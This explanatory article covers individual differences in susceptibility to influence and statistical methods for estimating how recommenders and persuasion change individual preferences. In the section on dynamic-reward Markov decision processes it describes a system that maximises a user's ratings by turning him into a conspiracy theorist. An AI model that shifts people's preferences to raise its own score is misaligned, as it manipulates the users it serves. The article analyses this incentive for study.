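# Unequal susceptibility to influence, and estimating how individual preferences change

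## Preferences that change, and what it means to be easily influenced

Preferences, meaning what a person wants or values, change with age and experience. They also change in response to what people see and hear, such as advertising, arguments, the videos a platform picks for them, and a chatbot's advice. People differ in how easily they are influenced. The same video feed may make one viewer enthusiastic about a subject within weeks and have no effect on another. These differences are hard to study because researchers can measure how a group's preferences shifted far more easily than how much an influence changed any one member's.

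*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example of preference change. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. Her preference state, meaning what she wants or values at a given time, has changed. The change from one preference state to the next, given what the person saw or heard in between, is called a transition.

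### Who is in the formula

A transition is uncertain, so researchers write it as a probability:

P(next state | current state, what the system did, person)

This describes how likely each possible next state is for a particular person, given their current state and the treatment they receive from the system. The system can be a recommender system (a program that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees), a chatbot, or a campaign that sends out messages.

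A formula for preference change can easily omit a term for the person. Omitting it amounts to assuming that everyone changes in the same way, unless the user's state includes whatever makes one person easier to influence than another. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) writes the dynamics as P(z′ | z, s), with no separate term for the user, where z is the user's internal state, z′ is the next state, and s is the list of items on the screen. The paper defines z broadly enough to cover such differences, as everything needed to predict the user's long-term behaviour. But in the simulation used to test a method for learning these dynamics from logged clicks, z held only the user's current preferences and beliefs about what the recommender would show next, so two simulated users who matched on both were interchangeable.

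The assumption is plainer still in Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, where each recommendation pulls a user part of the way towards the recommended item:

new preference = old preference + β × (item − old preference)

The thesis calls β the user's sensitivity parameter. It is the fraction of the gap between a user's taste and an item that the user closes after receiving the item. If β is 0.1, a user whose taste is at 0.2 on some scale moves to 0.28 after receiving an item at 1.0. β shrinks over time, on the grounds that early experiences shape tastes most. When the model is extended from one user to many, β has no user index, so at any given moment every user would close the same fraction of the gap. Users do differ in their initial tastes, in how often they turn up, and in the attributes the recommender has on file for them.

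Modellers mostly treat people as equally susceptible because the algebra is hard otherwise. In *On personal recommendations in social networks*, Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026) first give each person i a separate number, α_i, for how quickly a recommendation loses its force as it gets further from the person's present opinion. If a recommendation is half a unit away, someone with an α of 1 takes it at 78 per cent of its strength, and someone with an α of 4 at 37 per cent. (They call α "sensitivity" as well, although here a high value makes a person harder to influence.) They then set all the α_i equal, which reduces the network to an equation in one variable. They use it to show that a strong recommendation broadcast to everyone can backfire, because above a certain strength the whole population can settle at a second resting point, further from the target. With α at 4, that threshold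 is about 0.78 on a scale that ends at 1. With α at 2 or less there is no threshold, so whether a recommendation can backfire depends on α, which the model assumes is the same for everyone.

Other models include differences between individuals. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) gives each user a separate level of resistance to opinion change, which it calls stubbornness. It is harder to estimate these levels for real people than to include them in a model.

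### A system that can alter what it is scored on

An AI system that learns by maximising a score people give it has an incentive to influence those people. Carroll and colleagues model this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an agent that acts step by step, using a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. In the dynamic-reward version, the reward function belongs to a human and depends on a parameter θ, the human's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the joint probability of the next external state s′ and the next cognitive state θ′, so the agent's action a can change what the person will count as good. In their example, Bob does not want to see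 conspiracy theories, and he rates the first step at which the system shows him some at −100. But the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. The total after three steps is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each based on his preferences at that step, will convert him. The model contains only one human, whose dynamics are known, and a person who reacted differently to the same material would need a separate transition function.

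### Three kinds of effect

Whether the system influenced Bob depends on what one compares him with, since he might have drifted towards conspiracy theories anyway. Carroll and colleagues compare how his reward function changes under the system with how it would have changed had the system done nothing. Statisticians define an effect by the same comparison. According to *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025), their notation goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on agricultural field trials, and Donald Rubin made it popular in the 1970s.

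Each person has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome if the person receives the influence and Y(0) is the outcome if the same person, over the same period, does not. The individual effect for person i is the difference:

individual effect = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

Suppose Y is 1 if a person still holds some preference at the end of the month and 0 if they have dropped it. Someone who would keep the preference without the influence but drop it with the influence has an individual effect of −1. Someone who would keep it only with the influence has an effect of +1. Everyone else has an effect of 0, including people who would drop the preference either way.

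Nobody ever observes this quantity, because a person either received the influence or did not, so one of the two outcomes is always missing. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) describes this as the fundamental problem of causal inference. Watching one person for a month without the influence and then for a month with it does not solve the problem, because by the second month the person is older, other things have happened, and preferences change on their own.

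The average effect is the mean of the individual effects over a population:

average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the mean. This can be estimated, because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, and a randomised experiment supplies both means. If a coin toss decides who gets the influence, the people who get it are on average like the people who do not. The treated group's mean then stands in for what everyone's mean would have been under treatment, and the control group's for what it would have been without. *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference* (2025) sets out the step and also where it breaks: when people end up with the treatment by some other route, such as their own choice, the treated are no longer a fair sample of everybody. People who install a new app are not like people who don't.

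The conditional average effect is the mean of the individual effects among people who share given characteristics X, such as age or hours of use:

conditional average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X]

If a fifth of a platform's users are under 18, and the average effect is −0.10 among them and zero among adults, the average effect over all users is −0.02. Without randomisation, estimating these effects also requires unconfoundedness, the condition given in *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (2026). This means that among people with the same characteristics X, who received the treatment must be unrelated to their potential outcomes. However finely a researcher divides people by X, each estimate is still an average over everyone in the group, so the effect on a particular seventeen-year-old may differ from −0.10.

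Writing just two outcomes per person also assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on what other people receive. This is usually a fair assumption for a field of wheat, but it is doubtful for a recommender, which learns from all its users at once. In the many-user model of Lankireddy and colleagues, frequent users tend to shift other users' preferences through the recommender, without any contact between them. A control group on the same platform may therefore be partly affected by the treatment.

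### Exposure and susceptibility

Two people's preferences can shift by the same amount for different reasons, because the shift depends on both exposure and susceptibility. Exposure is the amount and kind of influence a person receives. Susceptibility is how far a person's preference state moves for a given exposure.

In the update rule from Lankireddy and colleagues, suppose β differs between users but, for simplicity, stays constant over the month. Mira sees 500 recommendations for true-crime programmes and has a β of 0.001. Tom sees only 50 but reacts ten times as strongly, with a β of 0.01. By the end of the month, each has closed just over 39 per cent of the distance between their old taste and the recommended one, so a survey before and after would not distinguish them. If their feeds were swapped, Mira would close about 5 per cent of the distance with 50 recommendations, and Tom would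 close 99 per cent with 500. With the original feeds, a cap of 100 recommendations a month would have prevented most of Mira's shift but none of Tom's, because he saw only 50.

By the definition above, only Tom is easily influenced, but Mira is far easier to spot in ordinary usage data because a platform records what people watch, not how they react. A recommender's effect on an individual depends on both. If a user hardly opens the app, the effect will be near zero however suggestible they are.

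People also partly choose what they are exposed to. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes the "reinforcing spirals" view of media, in which people pick content that suits their interests, and the content then changes those interests, which guide the next pick. Someone who reacts strongly to true crime may well ask for more of it, and after a few months high susceptibility will look like high exposure. The paper also cites the Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model, a theory that attributes differences in people's reactions to personal characteristics, stage of development and social circumstances.

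### When a shift is a harm

None of these quantities is good or bad in itself. People seek advice to change their minds, and many are glad afterwards. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that not all preference shifts are unwanted, and they rejected the idea of a recommender designed to keep its users' tastes fixed. As a proxy for acceptable shifts, they used the shifts users would undergo if a recommender picked items at random. This proxy is crude, as they more or less admit.

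The mathematics of influence also doesn't settle whether the influence is desirable. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that the influence in an example like Bob's can seem desirable if the story changes and every number stays the same. If the conspiracy theories are replaced with violin practice that a beginner hates for the first week, the same −100 followed by +100s describes decent teaching. Changing the user may be the whole point of a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot.

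Li and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims harm must name an adverse outcome and then examine how it relates to use of the system. They mention studies of AI companions in which users felt less lonely for a while after a session. That change seems welcome, but finding out whether the same users came to rely too much on the companion would take a different measurement. A study might record clicks, stated opinions, mood or hours of use, and a feed that easily changes one of these in a person may not necessarily change another as easily. A finding about susceptibility therefore means little unless the reader knows which outcome the researchers measured.

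### A trial with a small difference

Suppose a platform wants to know whether a new recommender changes what its users want. Before the trial, every user states a preference, such as to follow local news or to spend less on clothes. The platform then randomly assigns half of them to the new recommender and keeps the other half, the control group, on the old one. At the end, it asks users about their preferences again. The outcome Y is 1 if a user still holds their original preference and 0 if not, regardless of why it changed or whether the user is better off for it.

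In the control group, the rate of keeping the stated preference is 0.90, so one user in ten dropped it without the new recommender. In the treated group, the rate is 0.89. Suppose the trial is large enough to ignore chance and users don't affect one another. The average effect is then 0.89 − 0.90 = −0.01, a drop of one percentage point. A product team would probably call that negligible and launch the recommender, but the average alone doesn't show how it affected any one user.

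## How many people can be moved when the average barely moves

The product team knows from the rates of 0.90 and 0.89 what share of users in each half of the trial kept their preference, but not whether the users who dropped theirs under the new recommender would have dropped it anyway. The new recommender may have made one user in a hundred drop a preference and made no difference to anyone else. Or it may have made eleven in a hundred drop one, and another ten in a hundred keep one they would otherwise have dropped. The trial would produce the same two rates in both cases.

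### Four types of user

With two recommenders and an outcome of either 0 or 1, only four types of user are possible. The last two columns of the table give each type's share of the two populations just described.

| Type of user | Old recommender | New recommender | Individual effect | Fewest moved off | Most moved off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the preference | keeps | keeps | 0 | 89% | 79% |
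| Moved off it | keeps | drops | −1 | 1% | 11% |
| Held to it | drops | keeps | +1 | 0% | 10% |
| Always drops it | drops | drops | 0 | 10% | 0% |

In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) calls the share of people with an individual effect of −1 the "fraction negatively affected." The word "negatively" implies that 1 is the better outcome, but in this trial the fraction is just the share of users whom the new recommender moved off their preference.

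The limits of 1 and 11 per cent follow from simple arithmetic. Let b be the share of users moved off their preference, c the share held to it, and d the share who always drop it. The trial gives two equations:

b − c = 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01

b + d = 1 − 0.89 = 0.11

Because c cannot be negative, b is at least 0.01. Because d cannot be negative, b is at most 0.11. It also cannot exceed 0.90, the share who keep the preference on the old recommender, though that limit has no force here. If μ₀ is the control group's mean outcome and μ₁ the treated group's, the general rule is:

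max{0, μ₀ − μ₁} ≤ fraction negatively affected ≤ min{μ₀, 1 − μ₁}

A larger trial would estimate the rates of 0.90 and 0.89 more precisely, but the range from 1 to 11 per cent would remain, because every value in it is consistent with those two rates. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a trial does not show how outcomes in one arm pair with outcomes in the other.

Kallus proves that the data determine the fraction exactly only when everyone with the same characteristics has the same outcome in at least one arm. Suppose every control user had kept their preference and 99 per cent of treated users had. The average effect would again be −0.01, but now exactly 1 per cent of users were moved off, because no one would have lost their preference without the new recommender. In general, the width of the range of possible fractions is the smallest of μ₀, 1 − μ₀, μ₁ and 1 − μ₁,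 so the range is widest when outcomes split evenly. In Kallus's example, half of users click on a page whichever version they see. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped half of all users from clicking and made the other half start.

The 11 per cent is an upper limit, reached only if every user who would have dropped the preference on the old recommender keeps it on the new one, which is hard to believe. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026) cautions that such a limit is the worst value compatible with the data, not evidence that so much harm occurs. But less extreme assumptions barely lower it. If what users do on one recommender had no bearing on what they would do on the other, the share moved off the preference would be 0.90 × 0.11, or 9.9 per cent. More plausibly, users who keep a preference on one recommender also tend to keep it on the other, but that tendency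 alone only guarantees that the share is at most 9.9 per cent. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, distrust all such assumptions because trial data cannot test them.

### What subgroups add

Researchers can narrow the range without extra assumptions if they know something about the users. Kallus applies the same limits to each group of people who share characteristics X, then averages over the groups:

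lower limit = −E[min{τ(X), 0}]

upper limit = E[min{μ(X,0), 1 − μ(X,1)}]

Here μ(X,0) and μ(X,1) are the mean outcomes in the control and treated arms among people with characteristics X, and τ(X) = μ(X,1) − μ(X,0) is their conditional average effect. The lower limit adds up the falls and counts every rise as zero.

Suppose heavy users make up 10 per cent of the platform, and on the old recommender both they and the other users keep their preference at a rate of 0.90. On the new one, the heavy users' rate is 0.60. If the overall rate is 0.89, the rate among the other users must have risen to about 0.922.

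| Group | Share of users | Old recommender | New recommender | Moved off, at least | Moved off, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 10% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 30% | 40% |
| Other users | 90% | 0.90 | 0.922 | 0% | 7.8% |
| All users | 100% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 3% | 11% |

When the team looks at the groups separately, the lower limit triples, from 1 to 3 per cent of all users. Heavy users had lowered the overall figure by 3 percentage points and the other users had raised it by 2, so it showed a loss of only 1 point. If both groups had moved in the same direction, their changes would not have offset each other, and the limit would have stayed at 1 per cent.

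The upper limit stays at 11 per cent because in both groups it equals the share of treated users who dropped their preference, and those shares average to 11 per cent. It falls only if some groups mostly keep their preferences and others mostly drop them, or more exactly, if μ(X,0) + μ(X,1) is above 1 in some groups and below 1 in others. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of users stated their preference so casually that only a fifth of them keep it on either recommender. Four fifths of this group drop it on the new recommender, but the new recommender can have changed the preferences of at most a fifth, because only a fifth would otherwise have kept them. Calculating the limit for this group separately lowers the limit for the whole platform from 11 to 8 per cent.

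Liang and Wu prove that dividing people more finely never widens the true range, and that four well-chosen groups are enough to reach the tightest limits the characteristics allow. But with real data, fine divisions can make the range look narrower than it is. In a small group, chance alone will push the treated rate above or below the control rate. The formula counts only the chance falls, so a researcher with hundreds of tiny groups could find "harm" in pure noise. Liang and Wu therefore favour few groups and choose them with data they don't use to compute the limits. Estimating τ(X) when there are many characteristics is a harder problem.

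Kallus tried the method on a French experiment in which unemployed people received standard benefits, counselling from a public provider or counselling from a private one. The outcome was whether a person found work within six months. Switching from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, so a policymaker might well have approved it, especially if it saved money. The lower limit on the share of people harmed by the switch was zero without information about the job seekers, but rose above zero when their characteristics were included, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people who would have found work in that time with private counselling would therefore not have found it with public counselling, although it is impossible to identify which people.

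It is also impossible to identify which users in the platform's trial were moved. Between 30 and 40 per cent of heavy users were moved off their preference, so most were not. These bounds do not account for spillover between users. Taylor and Eckles (2017) point out in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* that an intervention on a social network can harm people outside the treated group.

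### Assuming that nobody moves the other way

Assuming monotonicity, which means that the influence moves people in one direction only, gives a single number for the share of people moved. In the trial, this would mean that the new recommender never makes anyone keep a preference they would otherwise have dropped. The share held to their preference, c, is then zero, and the share moved off it equals the difference in rates, 1 per cent. People who take an average effect of −0.01 to mean that one user in a hundred changed are making this assumption, usually without noticing.

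Jun and Lee (2026), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, call the assumption "no backlash". They divide a message's audience into the already-persuaded, the never-persuadable, the treatment-persuadable and the treatment-contrarian. People in the last group would do what the message urges only if they did not receive it, and the assumption is that there are no such people. Jun and Lee note that an overly manipulative message may create some by provoking resistance.

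Subgroup figures can refute monotonicity. In the example with heavy users, the other users' rate rose from 0.90 to 0.922, so the new recommender must have led some of them, at least 2 per cent of all users, to keep a preference they would otherwise have dropped. A recommender could plausibly have both effects, since a feed that draws one user away from local news may remind another why they wanted to follow it.

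Finding no reversal in the average effect proves much less than finding one. Jun and Lee discuss a reform of the political content of China's high-school curriculum. The estimated effects on students' attitudes were either in the direction the government intended or statistically insignificant. These results are consistent with little backlash on average, but some students may still have reacted against a curriculum they found coercive.

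*Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) proposes a weaker assumption, that monotonicity holds for at least a share L of people instead of for everyone. If L is 95 per cent in the trial, at most 5 per cent of users keep their preference because of the new recommender, and between 1 and 6 per cent leave theirs because of it. The 95 per cent figure is hard to justify because it has to come from outside the trial.

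Combining several trials can sometimes show how many people moved when a single trial cannot. Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, assume that people who would behave alike without the treatment have the same chance of each outcome with it, whichever trial they are in. Let p be the chance that a user who would have kept the preference on the old recommender keeps it on the new one, and let q be the same chance for a user who would have dropped it on the old one. The first trial gives 0.90p + 0.10q = 0.89, which many pairs of values satisfy. Suppose that in a second trial, in another country, 70 per cent of users keep the preference on the old recommender and 77 per cent keep it on the new one, so that 0.70p + 0.30q = 0.77. Only p = 0.95 and q = 0.35 satisfy both equations, so the new recommender moved 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5 per cent, of users in the first trial off the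 preference.

The method needs trials whose control rates differ, so randomly splitting one trial in two does not help. With three or more trials, researchers can check whether one pair of values fits them all, although a good fit does not prove the assumption. In the heavy-user example, the assumption would fail if the two countries had different proportions of heavy users, because heavy users and others have the same control rate but react differently to the new recommender.

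### The persuasion rate

A campaign may have a small average effect because few people were left to persuade, or because it failed to persuade most of those who were. To tell these apart, economists use the persuasion rate. Among people who would not have taken some action without a message, it is the share who take it with the message:

persuasion rate = P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0)

Here Y is 1 if a person takes the action. In the platform's trial, the action is dropping the preference, and 90 per cent of users would have kept it on the old recommender. With monotonicity, the persuasion rate is the average effect divided by that share, 0.01/0.90, or 1.1 per cent. Without monotonicity, the rate could be as high as 0.11/0.90, or 12.2 per cent.

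Jun and Lee also define a backward rate. Among people who received the message and took the action, it is the share who would not have taken it without the message. In the trial, 11 per cent of treated users dropped their preference. The new recommender may have caused anywhere from one in eleven of those changes to all of them.

In many studies, researchers can randomise only the offer of a message and cannot make people watch or read it. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced a measure for this situation in 2007, in a study of Fox News and voting, and it became the usual estimate of the persuasion rate:

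usual estimate = (difference in action rates ÷ difference in exposure rates) × 1/(1 − control group's action rate)

Jun and Lee (2019), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, show that this formula does not, in general, give the persuasion rate of any population. The ratio in brackets is the effect on compliers, the people who see the message if and only if they get the offer. The factor after it involves the whole control group, whose members may have been more or less likely than the compliers to act anyway. The formula gives the persuasion rate if monotonicity holds and the message is seen by everyone with the offer and nobody else.

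An experiment with free subscriptions to *The Washington Post* shows how wrong the usual estimate can be. Among the 701 people whose data Jun and Lee analysed, 34.6 per cent of those with a subscription and 29.6 per cent of the control group reported voting for the Democratic candidate for governor. In the same two groups, 56.3 and 49.9 per cent read a newspaper at least several times a week. The usual formula gives a persuasion rate of 110 per cent from these figures, which is impossible. Assuming monotonicity, Jun and Lee put the rate for the whole sample between 7 and 63 per cent. Their estimate for compliers is 81 per cent, but the sample is so small that the 80 per cent confidence interval runs from 12 to 100 per cent.

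In the Fox News study, the limits on the persuasion rate for the general population are about 1 and 99 per cent, so the data contain almost no information about how persuasive the channel would be for the average person. For compliers, the people whose viewing depends on whether the channel is available, the rate is at least 12 or 37 per cent, depending on the statistical controls. A published persuasion rate may therefore describe compliers, and it would be a mistake to apply it to everyone else.

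### The average effect on the worst-affected users

Another approach is to rank users by individual effect, from most negative to most positive, and average the effect over the worst-affected share α, such as the worst-affected tenth (α = 10 per cent). When the outcome is 0 or 1, the users moved off their preference come first (effect −1, share b), then those the recommender does not affect (effect 0), then those it holds to their preference (effect +1, share c).

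If α is no larger than b, everyone in the worst-affected share has an effect of −1, and so does the average. For a larger α, the group also takes in unaffected users, who add nothing to the total of −b, so the average is −b/α. Once α exceeds 1 − c, the group starts to include users with an effect of +1. They make up α − (1 − c) of the population, and the average becomes:

(−b + α − 1 + c)/α = 1 − (1 − ATE)/α

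where ATE, the average effect over everyone, equals c − b. For any α, the correct expression is the largest of the three, so one formula covers every case:

average effect on the worst-affected share α = max{−1, −b/α, 1 − (1 − ATE)/α}

When α is 1, this equals the ordinary average effect. Kallus concludes that for outcomes of this kind, the average effect and the fraction negatively affected are all there is to know about individual effects.

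Let b be the share of users in the trial whom the new recommender moved off their preference. If b was only 1 per cent, the average effect on the worst-affected tenth of users was −0.10. If b was 11 per cent, everyone in that tenth lost their preference, and the average was −1. The subgroup figures raise the lower bound on b to 3 per cent, so the average for that tenth was −0.30 or worse.

That −0.30 is also the average effect among heavy users, who make up a tenth of the platform. In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus (2022) proves more generally that, for outcomes on any scale, the average effect on the worst-affected people is at least as bad as the average effect on the worst-affected groups that researchers can define by observed characteristics. The group figure is therefore a best case. Designers can also use the measure as an objective when building a system.

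### When outcomes lie on a scale

Many studies measure how strong a preference is instead of whether a person still has it. Analysts then often compare quantiles, such as the median or the 10th percentile, between the treated and control groups. This shows how the distribution of scores changed, but not how each person's score changed. Suppose five users rate their interest in local news from 0 to 100.

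| User | Old recommender | New recommender | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 90 | +80 |
| Ben | 30 | 10 | −20 |
| Chloe | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| Dev | 70 | 50 | −20 |
| Ewa | 90 | 70 | −20 |

Both recommenders produce the scores 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, so the mean and every quantile are unchanged. Yet four of the five users have lost interest, and the median individual effect is −20. *Distributional Treatment Effect with Latent Rank Invariance* (2024) points out that a quantile of individual effects guarantees something about how likely a person is to gain or lose, while a change in a quantile of outcomes does not. For example, if the 10th percentile of individual effects is −5, about nine in ten people lose no more than 5 points.

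The two measures agree if every user keeps the same rank under both recommenders, so that the most interested user under one is also the most interested under the other. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) calls this assumption implausible in many settings and adds that data generally cannot test it. If ranks change, comparing quantiles can understate the size of the individual effects but not overstate it, because the mean square of the differences between quantiles is never larger than the mean square of the individual effects (*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices*, 2022). For the five users, the first mean square is 0 and the second is 1,600.

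In an example from Kallus, scores in both arms of a trial follow the same bell-shaped distribution, with a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes, the average effect on the worst-affected tenth of people is −1.75 × √(2 − 2ρ). Nobody is affected when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.9, the worst-affected tenth lose 0.78 standard deviations on average, even though the trial would find no difference between the arms.

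Random assignment alone still supports some conclusions about individual effects on a scale. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) uses it to derive confidence intervals for the quantiles of these effects. To test a claim about one position in the ranking of effects, the method allows every effect above that position to be infinitely large, so its conclusions hold even in that case. As a result, the intervals for some quantiles are too wide to be useful.

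Economists disagree about whether a decision-maker should care how many individuals a treatment changes. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* argues that someone who must choose one treatment for everybody should look only at the distribution of outcomes under each treatment, which a trial reveals. On this view, the five users' scores give no reason to prefer either recommender. Kallus objects that this treats the choice as one between two lotteries over outcomes and ignores the people made worse off. The distributions may be enough for a platform that only wants a certain number of readers interested in local news, but not for judging whether a recommender changes what people want, since Ana's new interest does not undo the change in the other four.

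## Why group figures mislead about individuals

A randomised trial at least gives a fair estimate of the average effect, but most figures on what people watch and want don't come from randomised trials. They are averages for a region, an age group or a month, and a relationship between these averages can run the opposite way for every person in the data. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring how individuals behave from a pattern that holds only between groups or in totals.

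Even a single rate can mislead about individuals. *Ecological fallacy*, an online article for psychology researchers, gives the example of a survey in which about 1 per cent of teenagers had a panic attack in the past two weeks. This doesn't show that each teenager has a 1 per cent chance of a panic attack in any two weeks, because a few may have them often while most never do.

### Illiteracy in the 1930 census

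The classic demonstration is Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), which used the 1930 US census to correlate illiteracy with race and with birth abroad. Robinson calculated both individual correlations, in which each data point is a person, and ecological correlations, in which each data point is an area. For example, an ecological correlation compares the percentage of each state's people who were born abroad with the percentage who could not read and write.

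| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The regional figure for race has the right sign but is more than four times too large, and the one for birth abroad has the wrong sign. Someone with only the regional percentages would conclude that immigrants were more literate than other Americans, but about 10 per cent of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3 per cent of people born in the country. The sign is wrong because immigrants had mostly settled in regions where fewer of the native-born were illiterate.

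Totals for an area don't show how many people belong to two groups at once. New England had 76,000 Black residents aged ten and over, and 244,000 illiterate residents. Given only those totals, anywhere from none to all of the Black residents could have been illiterate. The actual number was about 4,000. Similarly, the two rates in the recommender trial didn't show what share of users had been influenced.

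Robinson concluded that ecological correlations, which are calculated from group figures, cannot substitute for individual ones. He knew that this cast doubt on several well-known studies of crime, voting and birth rates that used area figures because no others were available.

### Between people and within them

Robinson also gave an equation that links the correlations. Rearranged, it is:

r = η_X η_Y r_between + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_within

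Here r is the correlation over all individuals, r_between is the ecological correlation, and r_within is the average correlation among people in the same area. η_X² and η_Y² are the shares of the variation in X and Y that lie between areas. The total correlation is therefore the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part, which can have opposite signs. In 1930, most of the variation in literacy and birthplace was among people within the same region, so the between-group part had little weight, and the total correlation for immigrants was positive despite the ecological correlation of −0.619.

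The same split works when each "group" is one person and the data points are that person's days. The between-person association compares people's averages. The within-person association is how one person's outcome varies with that person's own exposure over time. For slopes, the formula is simpler:

total slope = w × slope between people + (1 − w) × slope within people

where w is the share of the variation in exposure that lies between people.

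Suppose three people use a chatbot companion for an average of 1, 2 and 3 hours a day, and their average attachment scores are 2, 4 and 6. Across the three people, an extra hour a day goes with a score 2 points higher, but within each person, an extra hour goes with a score 1 point lower.

| User | Light day | Usual day | Heavy day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0 hours, score 3 | 1 hour, score 2 | 2 hours, score 1 |
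| Jonas | 1 hour, score 5 | 2 hours, score 4 | 3 hours, score 3 |
| Karin | 2 hours, score 7 | 3 hours, score 6 | 4 hours, score 5 |

The slope is +2 between people and −1 within each person. A line through all nine points has a pooled slope of +0.5, because half of the variation in hours is between people. If each person's hours varied more from day to day, so that only a third of the variation was between people, the line would be flat. The pooled slope doesn't describe any of the three users, and its size depends partly on how regular their habits are.

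A company that looked only at averages might expect attachment to fall by 2 points if everyone used the companion for an hour less. If the slope within people is caused by the hours themselves, attachment would instead rise by 1 point. The slope may have another cause, though, because comparing people with themselves rules out fixed differences, such as age or temperament, but not things that change from day to day. For example, Ines may spend longer with the companion on days when she already feels detached from it.

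Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024) call typing a standard example in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*. People who type faster make fewer errors, because good typists are both quick and accurate. But anyone forced to type faster makes more errors.

### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within subgroups. The best-known case is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Within departments, women did about as well as men, and in some slightly better. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

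In a Twitter example from *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017), researchers grouped users by how many accounts they followed. In every group, the chance that a user shared a link rose with each further exposure to it. Across all users together, however, the chance seemed to rise with the first few exposures and then fall, as if repetition made people resistant. People who follow many accounts receive so many posts that they respond less to any one of them, and they are almost the only people who see the same link many times. The pooled curve falls because these less responsive users make up nearly all of its high end. A platform that limited repetition on the basis of that curve, hoping to increase sharing, would reduce it.

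Lerman proposes a shuffle test for such artefacts. In one study of online shopping, people seemed to spend a larger part of their budget on a purchase the longer they had waited since the last one, as if they were saving up. Researchers then swapped the prices at random among purchases, which should have removed the trend, but it remained. Frequent buyers tend to buy cheap things, so purchases after short gaps still look cheap after shuffling. Among people who had made exactly five purchases, the trend appeared in the real data but not in the shuffled data, which supports the idea that people do save up.

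The test helps only if a researcher has thought of the right way to divide people. A trend within a subgroup also may not hold within a person. Among Twitter users who follow the same number of accounts, those who see a link ten times may still differ in other ways from those who see it twice.

### When the membership changes

An average can also change because the people in the group change. Suppose a platform has 10 heavy users with an interest score of 50 in some subject and 90 light users with a score of 10, so the mean is 14. Over a year, the heavy users' scores rise to 60, the light users' scores stay at 10, and 60 new light users join with scores of 10. The mean falls to (10 × 60 + 150 × 10) / 160, or about 13.1, although nobody's score fell.

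The mean fell because heavy users went from 10 per cent of the platform to 6.25 per cent. This composition effect alone would have lowered the mean from 14 to 12.5, but a rise in heavy users' scores added back about 0.6. Among the original 100 users, the mean rose from 14 to 15, so following the same people over time would have given the right answer.

In *Averaging Gone Wrong*, Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016) analysed more than a billion Reddit comments from 2007 to 2014 and found that the average comment got shorter. But when they grouped users by the year of their first post, they found that in every cohort, the users who stayed wrote longer comments over time, after a sharp drop at the start. The overall average fell because later cohorts wrote shorter comments than earlier ones and made up a growing share of the site.

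Averages also mislead when people leave the group. Barbosa and colleagues found that Reddit users start out about as active as they will ever be, but that average posting rises with time on the site because less active users quit early. Lerman recounts an older example from the demographers Vaupel and Yashin. The rate at which released prisoners return to prison falls with time since release, and policymakers took this to mean that people calm down with age. But the rate would also fall in the same way if some never reoffended and the others reoffended at a constant high rate, because the second group would gradually return to prison, leaving mostly people who never reoffend.

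Users who leave before the end of a trial can hide an effect of influence in the same way. Out of every 1,000 treated users in the recommender trial, 110 dropped their preference, against 100 in the control group. If just 11 of those 110 close their accounts before the final survey and nobody else leaves, 890 of the 989 treated users surveyed still hold the preference. This is 90 per cent, the same as in the control group. Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because it balances the groups at the start and the users leave afterwards.

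### When a group can stand for one person

A snapshot of many people describes one person over time only if the process is ergodic, meaning that the mean, the spread and the correlations across people at one moment equal those of a single person over a long period. Peter Molenaar brought this idea from the physics of gases into psychology with *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004).

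In *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, Molenaar (2015) gives two requirements for processes that follow a normal distribution. The process must be stationary, meaning its mean is constant, it has no cycles, and the links between measurements depend only on the time between them. It must also be homogeneous, meaning every person follows exactly the same model.

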